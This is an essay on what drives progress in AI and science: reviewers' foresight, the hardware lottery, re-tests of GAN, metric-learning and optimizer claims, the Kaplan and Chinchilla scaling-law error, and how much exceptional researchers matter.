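In 2014, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If the committees agreed only because both could partly judge a paper's quality, the correlation between one committee's scores and that quality would be the square root of 0.55, or about 0.74. That correlation would be lower if the committees also shared some prejudices. A judgment made before there are any experimental results should be less accurate.

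Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the scores had no detectable relationship with citations. Among the rejected papers that they traced to later publication, those with higher scores were cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. Part of the difference may arise because the accepted papers had a narrow range of scores, as the grants did. Li and Agha also found the opposite pattern in the NIH data, with the strongest relationship among the best-scored applications and no sign that panels screened out research that few people would cite.

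### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

A field can misjudge an idea for decades. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had the main ingredients of modern neural networks, including backpropagation (the standard procedure for training them), and had built networks that could read handwritten digits. Interest then faded, and by the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, which were easier to train and analyse mathematically. Opinion changed quickly after AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin in 2012.

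Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, explains this delay in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that an idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks need many multiplications done at once. Ordinary processors were slow at this, but graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at it. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a large network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, researchers trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

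On Hooker's account, the sceptics of the 1990s were not necessarily bad judges. Neural networks often had no clear advantage on the computers then available, and a careful experiment would have shown that. The sceptics' mistake was to conclude that the idea itself was poor from how it performed on one kind of machine. Researchers could be making the same mistake now. Today's chips specialize in the operations that current networks use, so a researcher who tries something different may find that it runs slowly and drop it for that reason.

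The success of neural networks may also reflect good judgment about which ideas to pursue. A few researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, kept working on them after most of their colleagues had lost interest. But people remember these three because they turned out to be right. Testing whether their judgment was unusually good would require counting the researchers who were just as loyal to unfashionable ideas that never worked, and nobody has done this.

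### A few large bets or many small ones

Whether poor foresight favours trying many ideas depends on how many resources an idea needs before it can succeed. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas, one of which is good, and enough money for either one large project or ten small ones. A large project on the good idea succeeds 90% of the time, and a small one succeeds 30% of the time. Running all ten small projects gives a 30% chance of success. A single large project does as well only if the laboratory can pick the good idea at least a third of the time. If the laboratory picks at random, the large project has a 9% chance of success.

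Now suppose that the good idea shows its value mainly at large scale, so that a small project on it succeeds only 5% of the time. The ten small projects together have a 5% chance of success, while one large project on an idea chosen at random has a 9% chance. Putting everything into one large project can therefore be sensible even for a laboratory that cannot tell which idea is good. Neural networks before 2012 were arguably such a case, because small trials on the machines available then could not have shown whether the idea was good.

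Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick only the best fifth of grant applications, and that a lottery then decide which of those to fund. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant programmes. A lottery saves reviewers' time and avoids a false impression of precision. It would also discard whatever information the scores contain, which could be a loss if panels can recognize the very best proposals. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest.

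Different judges can also make different mistakes. If five funders each have a 20% chance of backing an unfashionable idea and decide independently, the idea has a 67% chance of being funded by at least one of them. If all five follow the same opinion, the chance is 20%. Cortes and Lawrence defend inconsistent reviewing on similar grounds, because it at least keeps one type of paper from being rejected every time. Hinton's group survived partly on money from a Canadian research institute that supported neural networks when few others would.

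So a field can pursue many ideas even if each laboratory concentrates on a few, as long as the laboratories choose different ones. This explains how Sutskever can complain, without contradicting himself, both that large companies spread their compute over too many lines of work and that all companies are doing the same thing.

### Where taste comes from

The studies of foresight measure judgment at one moment. Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, thinks that researchers build up this judgment, or taste, by observing experiments, their own or other people's, and that some learn more from each one than others. He also thinks that taste declines, because people forget and because what they learned about one generation of methods applies less and less as the field moves on.

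A simple equation can express this idea:

experience next year = (1 − d) × experience this year + experiments observed

Here d is the share of experience that goes out of date each year. If a laboratory observes 1,000 experiments a year and d is 25%, its experience settles at the equivalent of 4,000 experiments. If it doubles its compute and runs 2,000 a year, its experience rises to 5,000 after one year and 5,750 after two, and eventually approaches 8,000. If it stops experimenting, it loses more than half of its experience within three years.

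Suppose also that the share of experiments that test a worthwhile idea grows with the square root of experience. Doubling the compute then immediately doubles the number of useful results, and better choices of experiment eventually raise that number to 2.8 times the original. The elasticity of results with respect to compute is 1 in the short run and 1.5 in the long run. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast taste fades or how much an extra experiment improves it. Good ideas also become scarcer, which reduces the long-run gain.

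Sourbut doubts that laboratories can get taste in other ways. Thinking longer before each experiment helps, but he expects the returns to diminish steeply, much like the returns from scoring more ideas in the selection formula. Adding people helps little unless they learn unusually quickly from what they see or the team pools its members' knowledge well.

Some of the evidence on prediction fits his account. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 52% to 77% after Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of past research. The same training raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model whose knowledge ended in 2021, only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 reasoned less well and that its knowledge of the field was out of date. Bansal and colleagues mention a separate study in which records of earlier experiments improved models' predictions.

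The human experts fit less well, since they had years of experience and still did no better than chance. This may be because they had learned largely from published papers, which report many more successes than failures. If so, a company that runs thousands of experiments has better material to learn from than outsiders who read its papers, because its own records contain both.

Sourbut's account also makes it harder to separate selection from compute. If taste comes from experiments, a company that spends more on experimental compute gets more trials now and better judgment about later ones. A small laboratory can save some of that money by hiring people who watched many experiments elsewhere, but their advantage will shrink each year unless the laboratory has enough compute for them to keep learning.

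## Does better method speed up progress?

A laboratory that misreads an experiment learns the wrong lesson from it. In the earlier accounting of experiments, researchers using weak methods missed half of the good ideas they tested and accepted 49 false leads along with 10 real results. Several groups have taken a popular line of machine-learning research and retested its claimed improvements under equal conditions. Their results give some idea of how much damage weak methods do in practice.

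### How a worthless change comes to look useful

Suppose a researcher invents an optimizer that is exactly as good as the old one. Both have hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each update moves the model's internal numbers. She tries 20 settings for her optimizer and copies one typical setting for the old optimizer from an earlier paper. If scores vary from setting to setting along a bell curve, the best of 20 is about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so her optimizer looks clearly better only because she tried more settings for it.

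Chance can also make a worthless optimizer look like an improvement. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different scores. If a researcher compares one run of each method, the worthless optimizer wins half the time. If she runs it five times and compares the best result with a single run of the other method, it wins five times out of six. Researchers also tend to publish only the wins.

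A gain can also be real but of little use, because it shrinks as models grow and the researcher has measured it only on a small one. Some other methods help more in large models. The next researcher may then copy the weak results she reported for the old method into his own comparison. Nobody has cheated, but other groups will spend researchers' time and compute building on a method that adds nothing.

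### Testing old claims again

The first large re-test covered generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The design dates from 2014, and researchers soon proposed many variants. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions on four sets of images, using the same underlying network for nearly all of them. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each version, then retrained it at its best setting with 50 different seeds. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on a single GPU.

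"Are GANs Created Equal?" found no evidence that any variant of generative adversarial networks (GANs) it tested consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. With a small tuning budget, the methods were statistically indistinguishable. A "bad" method with a large budget could also beat a "good" one with a small budget. The paper concluded that improvements might come from computation and tuning more than from new algorithms.

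Their own results show more difference between variants than that conclusion suggests. On the error score they used, where lower is better, a 2017 variant named WGAN had a slightly better average than the 2014 version on two image sets and a clearly better one on the other two. On photographs of celebrities, WGAN scored 41 and the 2014 version 55. A refinement of WGAN reached 30 on the same photographs but did badly on handwritten digits. *StudioGAN* (2022), which used a shared codebase, also reports differences, for example that one well-known design tends to make more varied but lower-quality images than another. The re-test therefore shows that the GAN papers had not established which variants were better, but it does not show that none were.

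Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found a clearer case in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for recognizing faces or searching for products. Some papers reported more than double the scores of a standard method from 2006. But the newer papers often used stronger networks, and many chose their settings using the test data. Musgrave and his colleagues gave the old and new methods the same network, tuned each one separately on data outside the test set, and repeated the runs. Most of the difference disappeared, and the improvement over more than a decade was marginal.

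In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published modifications to the Transformer in one codebase, training models of similar size or cost. Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference. Many of the useful ones changed the Transformer only slightly, added parameters or computation, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. This last group suggests that some gains depend on unreported details of the code. However, the team mostly kept the same hyperparameters for every modification, which may have hidden gains that require different settings.

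### Optimizers, old and new

The newest of these re-tests shows how large an effect tuning can have. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, although many papers claim that an alternative trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025; not the team that studied predictions of research outcomes) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers.

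Several of the earlier papers had used an AdamW setup copied from the published recipe for GPT-3 as their baseline. Changing only its learning rate made training a small model up to twice as fast. An optimizer no better than well-tuned AdamW would look twice as fast when compared with a baseline that trains at half its proper speed, and most of the papers had claimed no more than a twofold speedup.

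To avoid this, they tuned every optimizer in the same way. They went through the hyperparameters one at a time, trying a range of values for each while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it clearly improved the result. They repeated this until no change helped. Giving all optimizers the same settings would also have been unfair, because weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's numbers small, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion.

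Wen, Hall and colleagues measured an optimizer's speed by how much text it needs to reach a given quality. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens (pieces of words) and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the second has a speed-up of 1.3. After tuning, no optimizer exceeded 1.4. The best ones reached 1.3 to 1.4 on models with 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved scores on standard benchmarks. Extending the trend, the researchers predict that Muon, one of the best at small sizes, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if trained on the usual amount of text for that size.

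On a final training run costing $400 million, as estimated for GPT-4.5, a twofold speed-up would save $200 million, while a 1.1-fold speed-up would save about $36 million.

Sophia, one of the rivals, shows how hard it is to compare optimizers fairly. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW needs a much lower learning rate when the text is badly shuffled. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. Another optimizer, Soap, had a claimed 1.4-times speed-up, close to what the re-test found. Its inventors had tuned AdamW separately.

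Equal tuning did not settle which optimizer is best. Semenov and colleagues (2025) published another careful comparison the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, in which two relatives of AdamW beat Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues think the main reason is that Semenov's team used far less text for each update of its small models, which suited the few chips it had. The best optimizer may therefore depend on the hardware, and it also changed with the amount of training text. Neither study included a model as large as those that companies release. At least one company has used a variant of Muon at that scale, to train the Chinese model Kimi K2.

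A 2021 re-test of optimizers had already shown that most claimed speed-ups came from unequal tuning, which was still common in 2025.

### A wrong exponent

False leads about optimizers cost the field a good deal of attention. A mistake about how to use a training budget cost it part of its largest training runs. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

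so on a fixed budget, a model twice as large can read only half as much text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many small models to find the best balance. They concluded that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The paper influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it.

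Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found an exponent of about 0.5. This means that model size and the amount of training text should each grow by a factor of 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a large range of tests, and it needed much less compute to run than Gopher.

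The formula they fitted to their results can be used to estimate how much compute the mistake wasted. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its size and the amount of text it has read. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists two versions of the formula, the original and a later correction by other researchers. A model that balanced size and text well could have matched Gopher's loss with about a third of Gopher's compute under the original formula, or about half under the corrected one. The compute used for notable models grows about fourfold a year, so the mistake set developers back by six to ten months.

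The mistake also didn't show at the scale Kaplan and colleagues studied. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient in that range and differ in efficiency only with more computing power. They add that nobody knows how closely many developers followed either rule.

Much of the disagreement between the two teams comes from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the layers that convert between words and the model's internal numbers, which are a tiny part of a large model but most of a very small one. Under the relationship Pearce and Song fitted between the two counts, a model counted as having one million parameters really had about 5.7 million, while one counted as having a billion had 1.05 billion. Going from the first to the second looks like a thousandfold increase in size but is really about 180-fold. This made the best model size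 seem to grow faster with compute than it did.

Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, and counted their parameters in Kaplan's way. The simulated data gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.74 when counting Kaplan's way and 0.49 when counting all parameters.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated Kaplan's procedure with real training runs and corrected it one step at a time.

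| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning each model size separately, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The table starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's unadjusted result was 0.88. His team had noticed a problem with its settings for small models and corrected for it in the published figure.

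Warmup is the first phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warmup, about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many of the small models should have finished training by then. The extra text they needed to get through the warmup made it look as if small models needed a lot of text and larger ones relatively little more.

Hoffmann and colleagues instead blamed the error on Kaplan's fixed schedule for lowering the learning rate later in training. Porian and colleagues found that this accounted for only a small part of the gap, and that a constant learning rate could also produce the right exponent. Pearce and Song agreed. Hoffmann and colleagues had therefore corrected the error without fully understanding its cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a related account, tracing the error to the use of early stages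 of training runs.

Porian and colleagues used roughly as much compute as Kaplan had, and their final procedure predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Including the search for good settings, it took about 1/1,600 of Gopher's training compute. So better method alone might have prevented the error in 2020. But they knew which answer they were looking for, and a team that didn't might have stopped correcting at 0.6.

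### From small runs to large ones

Every developer of large models has to extrapolate as Kaplan did, because no one can afford to try many designs at full size. Developers usually train a series of models, each several times larger than the last, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. Small errors in the curve grow quickly as it is extended. Using an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 makes the recommended model size 1.7 times as large for each tenfold increase in compute, and about eight times as large after four such increases.

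The same approach works for hyperparameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues found the best settings for 12 combinations of model size and amount of text, then fitted formulas to predict the settings for a larger model. The predicted settings did almost exactly as well as those found by tuning AdamW in full at 1.2 billion parameters. Greg Yang and colleagues developed μP, which changes how a network is set up so that the best learning rate stays about the same as the network gets wider. In 2022 they reported tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% of the computing power needed to train the larger model.

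Predictions of loss can be very accurate. OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Porian and colleagues tested a prediction of their own with a model of 901 million parameters, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. The losses extrapolated well only after they had tuned the small models properly, so losses that do not follow a smooth curve may mean that something is wrong with the experiments.

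Predicting which of two methods will win is harder, because the difference between them is often smaller than the error in either curve. Semenov and colleagues found almost the same ranking of optimizers at 210 million parameters as at 124 million, but the larger size is less than double the smaller. Over the ninefold range that Wen, Hall and colleagues tested, the best new optimizers stayed ahead but lost most of their lead. A laboratory that tested only the smallest size would have picked a winner correctly but badly overestimated its advantage at larger sizes.

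Users care about a model's abilities rather than its loss, and OpenAI could predict only some of GPT-4's abilities. The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute, so it doesn't give the best model for every purpose. Companies now often train smaller models on much more text than it recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Researchers can extrapolate well across similar models when they know what they want to predict. They have less evidence for a new principle of learning, because nobody has yet trained the larger models that would show whether its performance keeps improving smoothly with scale.

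### Shared tests and what they miss

Machine learning has advanced quickly even though much of its published progress is doubtful. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho argues that the field moves fast because its members share their data, share code that others can run, and compete on common benchmarks, a combination he calls "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can download the best existing method in the morning, confirm its score, change one part and know by evening whether the change helped. If it did, everyone else can start from there the next day. In many other sciences, repeating a colleague's experiment takes months. Donoho attributes much of what people take for an AI revolution to this way of working, which other fields could copy.

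ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which AlexNet won its competition, provides some evidence in his favour. Thousands of researchers had tuned their systems against the same test photographs for years, so the systems might have been fitted to the quirks of those photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by the same procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, so the original test had exaggerated how good the systems were. But the systems that had been best on the old photographs were still best on the new ones.

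The re-tests count against a strong version of Donoho's argument. GANs, metric learning and optimizers all had public data and common measures, and often public code, yet researchers in these fields misjudged their progress for years. A benchmark shows that a system scored higher, but not which part of the system was responsible. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google complained in *Winner's Curse?* (2018) that the field rewarded beating a benchmark more than finding out why a method worked, and that its standards of evidence had not kept up with its pace. Shared code made the re-tests possible, but someone still had to spend months on work that produced no new method.

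Computing power could instead explain the field's speed. Machine learning gained cheap graphics chips and frictionless sharing at about the same time, so its history can't be used to separate their effects. The leading AI companies have also stopped publishing most of their methods, and there is little sign that they have slowed down. Sharing may matter less than Donoho thinks, or a company with thousands of employees may have enough sharing inside it.

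### More papers and less progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worry about sciences that lack such checks. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They partly blame the growth in papers itself. Like Chu and Evans, they think a flood of papers buries unusual ideas, and they add that universities reward the number of publications because it is easy to count. If they are right, making papers easier to produce would not speed up progress, because the supply of papers is not what limits it.

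Weak methods can waste other researchers' time. Reviewers seldom look at the code behind a paper, and researchers often don't share it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to errors in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A typical error is testing a model on data it was trained on, which makes its predictions look much more accurate than they are. Someone who relies on such a paper may lose months. Doubling the number of papers without improving the checks doubles the number of errors that other scientists have to find.

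One good reply is that progress per paper can fall because the remaining problems are harder, in which case the flood of papers is a symptom and not the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that explanation, since new fields keep opening up with easy problems, but they offer no measurement to distinguish the two explanations. Another good reply is that they reason about AI similar to the language models of mid-2025, whereas the people who promise rapid scientific progress are thinking of much more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help by finding errors in papers and reproducing their results.

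Their argument fits academic science better than it fits an AI company. A company that trains its next model with a worthless optimizer loses its own money, so it has a reason to check. Even so, companies spent two years training models that were too large for their datasets, despite having the same reason to check.

### Can method replace compute?

Some errors are random, and compute can reduce them. The laboratory with 1,000 experiments and 49 false leads could run every test twice and average the results. It could then set a stricter standard that passes only 1% of the worthless ideas instead of 5%, while still passing half of the good ones. This would leave the same 10 real results but only about 10 false leads. The repeats add 1,000 runs but avoid 39 follow-up projects, so they save compute overall if each follow-up uses more than about 26 small tests would. It easily can when the next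 step is a much larger model.

Other errors are systematic, and repeating an experiment doesn't remove them. A hundred runs of a badly tuned AdamW give a precise estimate of its speed with that tuning, but not of its speed when tuned well. Larger experiments can sometimes make up for poor method. Porian and colleagues point out that all the faults in Kaplan's procedure would have mattered less in larger models, where the last layer is negligible and the warmup is short by comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues may have reached the right exponent partly for this reason, since most of their models were larger than most of Kaplan's. But training larger models takes more compute than correcting the procedure, for example by counting the last layer.

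Once researchers find a better method, it multiplies the value of their compute. Knowing the Chinchilla rule was as useful as having two to three times the compute at Gopher's budget, but it made almost no difference at Kaplan's. As with the Transformer, the companies with the most chips had the most to gain.

Good method also uses compute and people. Porian and colleagues used more compute to search for settings than to run the experiment that needed them. The gain from correcting an error also comes only once. After Chinchilla, developers could not save the same compute again, while the supply of chips kept growing every year.

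## Do a few exceptional researchers make most of the difference?

People choose the ideas and design the tests, so a laboratory might gain more from finding a few researchers who do both unusually well than from hiring many ordinary ones. Scientific output is very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², a rule now called Lotka's law. Under this rule, for every 100 authors with one paper, there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) reports that the most-cited 1% of scientists held 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015.

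Small differences in ability can produce big gaps in output. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper takes about eight abilities, such as finding a good problem and knowing when to stop, and that a researcher's output depends on the product of these abilities. Someone 50% better at each would publish about 25 times as much.

Similar gaps can also appear without any differences in ability. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described a process in which each new paper comes either from a new author or from an existing one, and an existing author's chance of writing it is proportional to the number of papers she has already written. When new authors are rare, half of all authors end up with one paper, a sixth with two and about one in 110 with ten. For large n, the share of authors with n papers falls off as 1/n², as Lotka found.

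The sociologist Robert Merton called this tendency of success to attract more success the Matthew effect. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a comparison of grant applicants close to the cut-off. Those who narrowly won received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost, though the two groups were presumably about equally good. A laboratory that hires the people with the longest publication lists may therefore be selecting partly for past luck.

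### Luck times a personal factor

One way to separate a scientist's ability from luck is to compare the scientist's papers with one another. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) did this for 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, counting the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

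If luck were the whole story, physicists who published equally often would do equally well on average. They didn't. Some had consistently well-cited papers and others consistently ignored ones, so the model adds a personal factor:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, which follows the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a number that stays the same throughout a scientist's career. The logarithms of both roughly follow a bell curve. Sinatra and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.93 for the logarithm of p and 0.21 for that of Q, which implies that Q accounts for about 18% of the variation between papers (on a logarithmic scale) and luck for the rest. A scientist one standard deviation above the average in Q gets about 1.6 times the usual number of citations, while a project one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times.

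Even so, Q matters a great deal for the biggest successes. These variances imply that if all the physicists published equally often, the 10% with the highest Q would write about 43% of the top 1% of papers, while the half with the lowest Q would write only about 10% of those papers.

Writing more papers helps less than having a high Q. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect her best one to get about 30 citations. With a Q of 10, she could expect 250. Sinatra and colleagues stress that doubling the number of papers adds only seven citations to the best paper at the lower Q but more than 50 at the higher one. Both gains are a little over 20%, so writing more helps everyone by about the same proportion, and a high Q multiplies the number of citations gained.

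The personal factor, Q, was also fairly stable. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

It is much less clear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues point out that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution. The database held 236,884 physicists, and the sample also leaves out people who quit research early, perhaps after some bad luck.

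*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 scientists with equal talent and 25 papers each. They copied most of their references from earlier papers and were more likely to copy references to authors who already had many citations. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three of the 25 most-cited papers. Under pure chance, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. Simkin also reports that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of their comparison curves, which exaggerated how much better their model fits than a model of pure luck.

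So reputation can produce what looks like a high Q, but it probably doesn't fully explain Q. If it did, a scientist's Q should rise as she becomes better known, and Sinatra and colleagues saw no systematic rise. The scientists in Simkin's simulation also publish all their papers at the same moment, so it can't show whether early papers predict later ones. His other evidence is harder to dismiss. Only 22 of 60 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, appear on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, so citation counts are mostly a poor measure of what made these winners exceptional.

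Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate a lasting personal advantage from temporary momentum in about 14,000 open-source software careers. They measured each project's success by how many other software packages came to depend on it. If a programmer has a lasting advantage, her first and twentieth projects should be as similar in success as her first and second, but if one success helps the next, the similarity should fade as projects get further apart. About a fifth of the similarity lasted and the rest faded. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) also describes careers in which the best works come close together. Someone hired right after a run of successes may therefore do less well than the employer expects.

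### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

Citation records can't show what would happen without a particular researcher. In a few historical cases, though, scientists disappeared for reasons unrelated to their work, and in one of those cases equipment was lost too.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Both losses were much worse in some departments than in others. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these differences to estimate how each kind of loss affected research in physics, chemistry and mathematics departments. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output was still lower in 1980. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the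 department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others.

This test compares people directly with equipment, and people mattered much more. But it mostly shows that they were harder to replace. A university with enough money and materials can rebuild a laboratory, but it could not replace a leading physicist that way. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) links the quick recovery to the fact that the equipment was generic and could be bought on the market. AI chips are also a standard product, but they are expensive and often scarce, and a company that lost a tenth of them could not necessarily buy more that year. AI companies also depend on their chips, whereas a mathematics department in 1944 could do without most of its building.

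The dismissals also hurt the German departments more than they hurt science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States, so they could still make discoveries there even if their old departments never recovered. The departmental figure is relevant to a company worried about a rival hiring its best people, but it is less useful for judging how fast a whole field advances.

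### When a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. The drop depended more on whether they had worked on ideas similar to the star's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that the stars contributed more through their ideas than through daily contact.

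This loss can add up because a star can have many collaborators. If 50 people each become 6% less productive, the combined loss equals the output of three of them, and the star's own work is lost as well.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar areas whose stars lived. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in those areas, but papers by everyone else increased by 8.6% on average. Many of these other researchers were new to the area. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

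The newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of the field while she was alive. The economists think stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". A star can therefore make her collaborators more productive while also keeping other good people out. A company that puts its best researcher in charge of all experiments takes a similar risk, because her colleagues may not get the computing power to test ideas she dislikes.

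Both studies concern people who were already eminent. When a leading scientist dies at 60, the field loses whatever she would have done next but keeps the discoveries that made her a leader. The studies could therefore easily understate what exceptional people contribute over a lifetime.

### Talent that arrives and talent that goes missing

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, NBER, 2012) reports that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 30% of them to the United States. Because they had developed some areas of mathematics much further than others, Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet strengths with Americans whose work did not.

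American mathematicians in the overlapping areas published less after the Soviet mathematicians arrived. They were more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a major paper. The total output of mathematicians already in the country fell by roughly as much as the newcomers added. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

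This looks like a bottleneck, though the scarce inputs were probably jobs and journal pages. A laboratory could get a similar result if it hired excellent researchers but kept its experimental compute fixed. The newcomers would take chips away from existing staff, and the laboratory would gain only to the extent that the newcomers used the chips better. Such a gain is also hard to see in paper counts, because a deep theorem takes up as much journal space as a routine one.

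An earlier migration had a more positive effect. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied chemists who had fled the Nazis. American patents rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from inventors whom the émigrés had attracted to those fields, while established American inventors became no more productive. The American chemical industry perhaps had more room for newcomers than American mathematics departments did sixty years later.

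In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked for talent that never reaches research. They followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students, into adult life. Contestants in a given year all face the same problems, so their scores can be compared across countries. Each additional point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations.

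Contestants from the poorest countries published about a third less than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received less than half the citations. Some may have chosen medicine or banking and done useful work there, but the pattern suggests that the supply of exceptional researchers isn't fixed. The field gains little when one laboratory hires a star from another, unless she works better in her new job, but recruiting someone who would otherwise never have done research adds to the supply.

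### Would someone else have found it?

The main objection to giving exceptional people so much credit is that others often make the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus. In 1961 Merton reported on 264 such cases, which he called multiples. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and a few had as many as nine. He concluded that discoveries come when a field is ready for them, so losing one scientist usually delays a discovery without preventing it.

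A simple model of chance gives a rough idea of how often one person is essential. Suppose many researchers each have the same small chance of making a particular discovery within some period. The number who make it then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the number of discoveries made three times divided by the number made twice equals a third of the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. Merton's counts of 51 triple and 179 double discoveries imply an average of about 0.85. With that average, 43% of possible discoveries go unmade during the period, 36% have exactly one discoverer and 21% have two or more.

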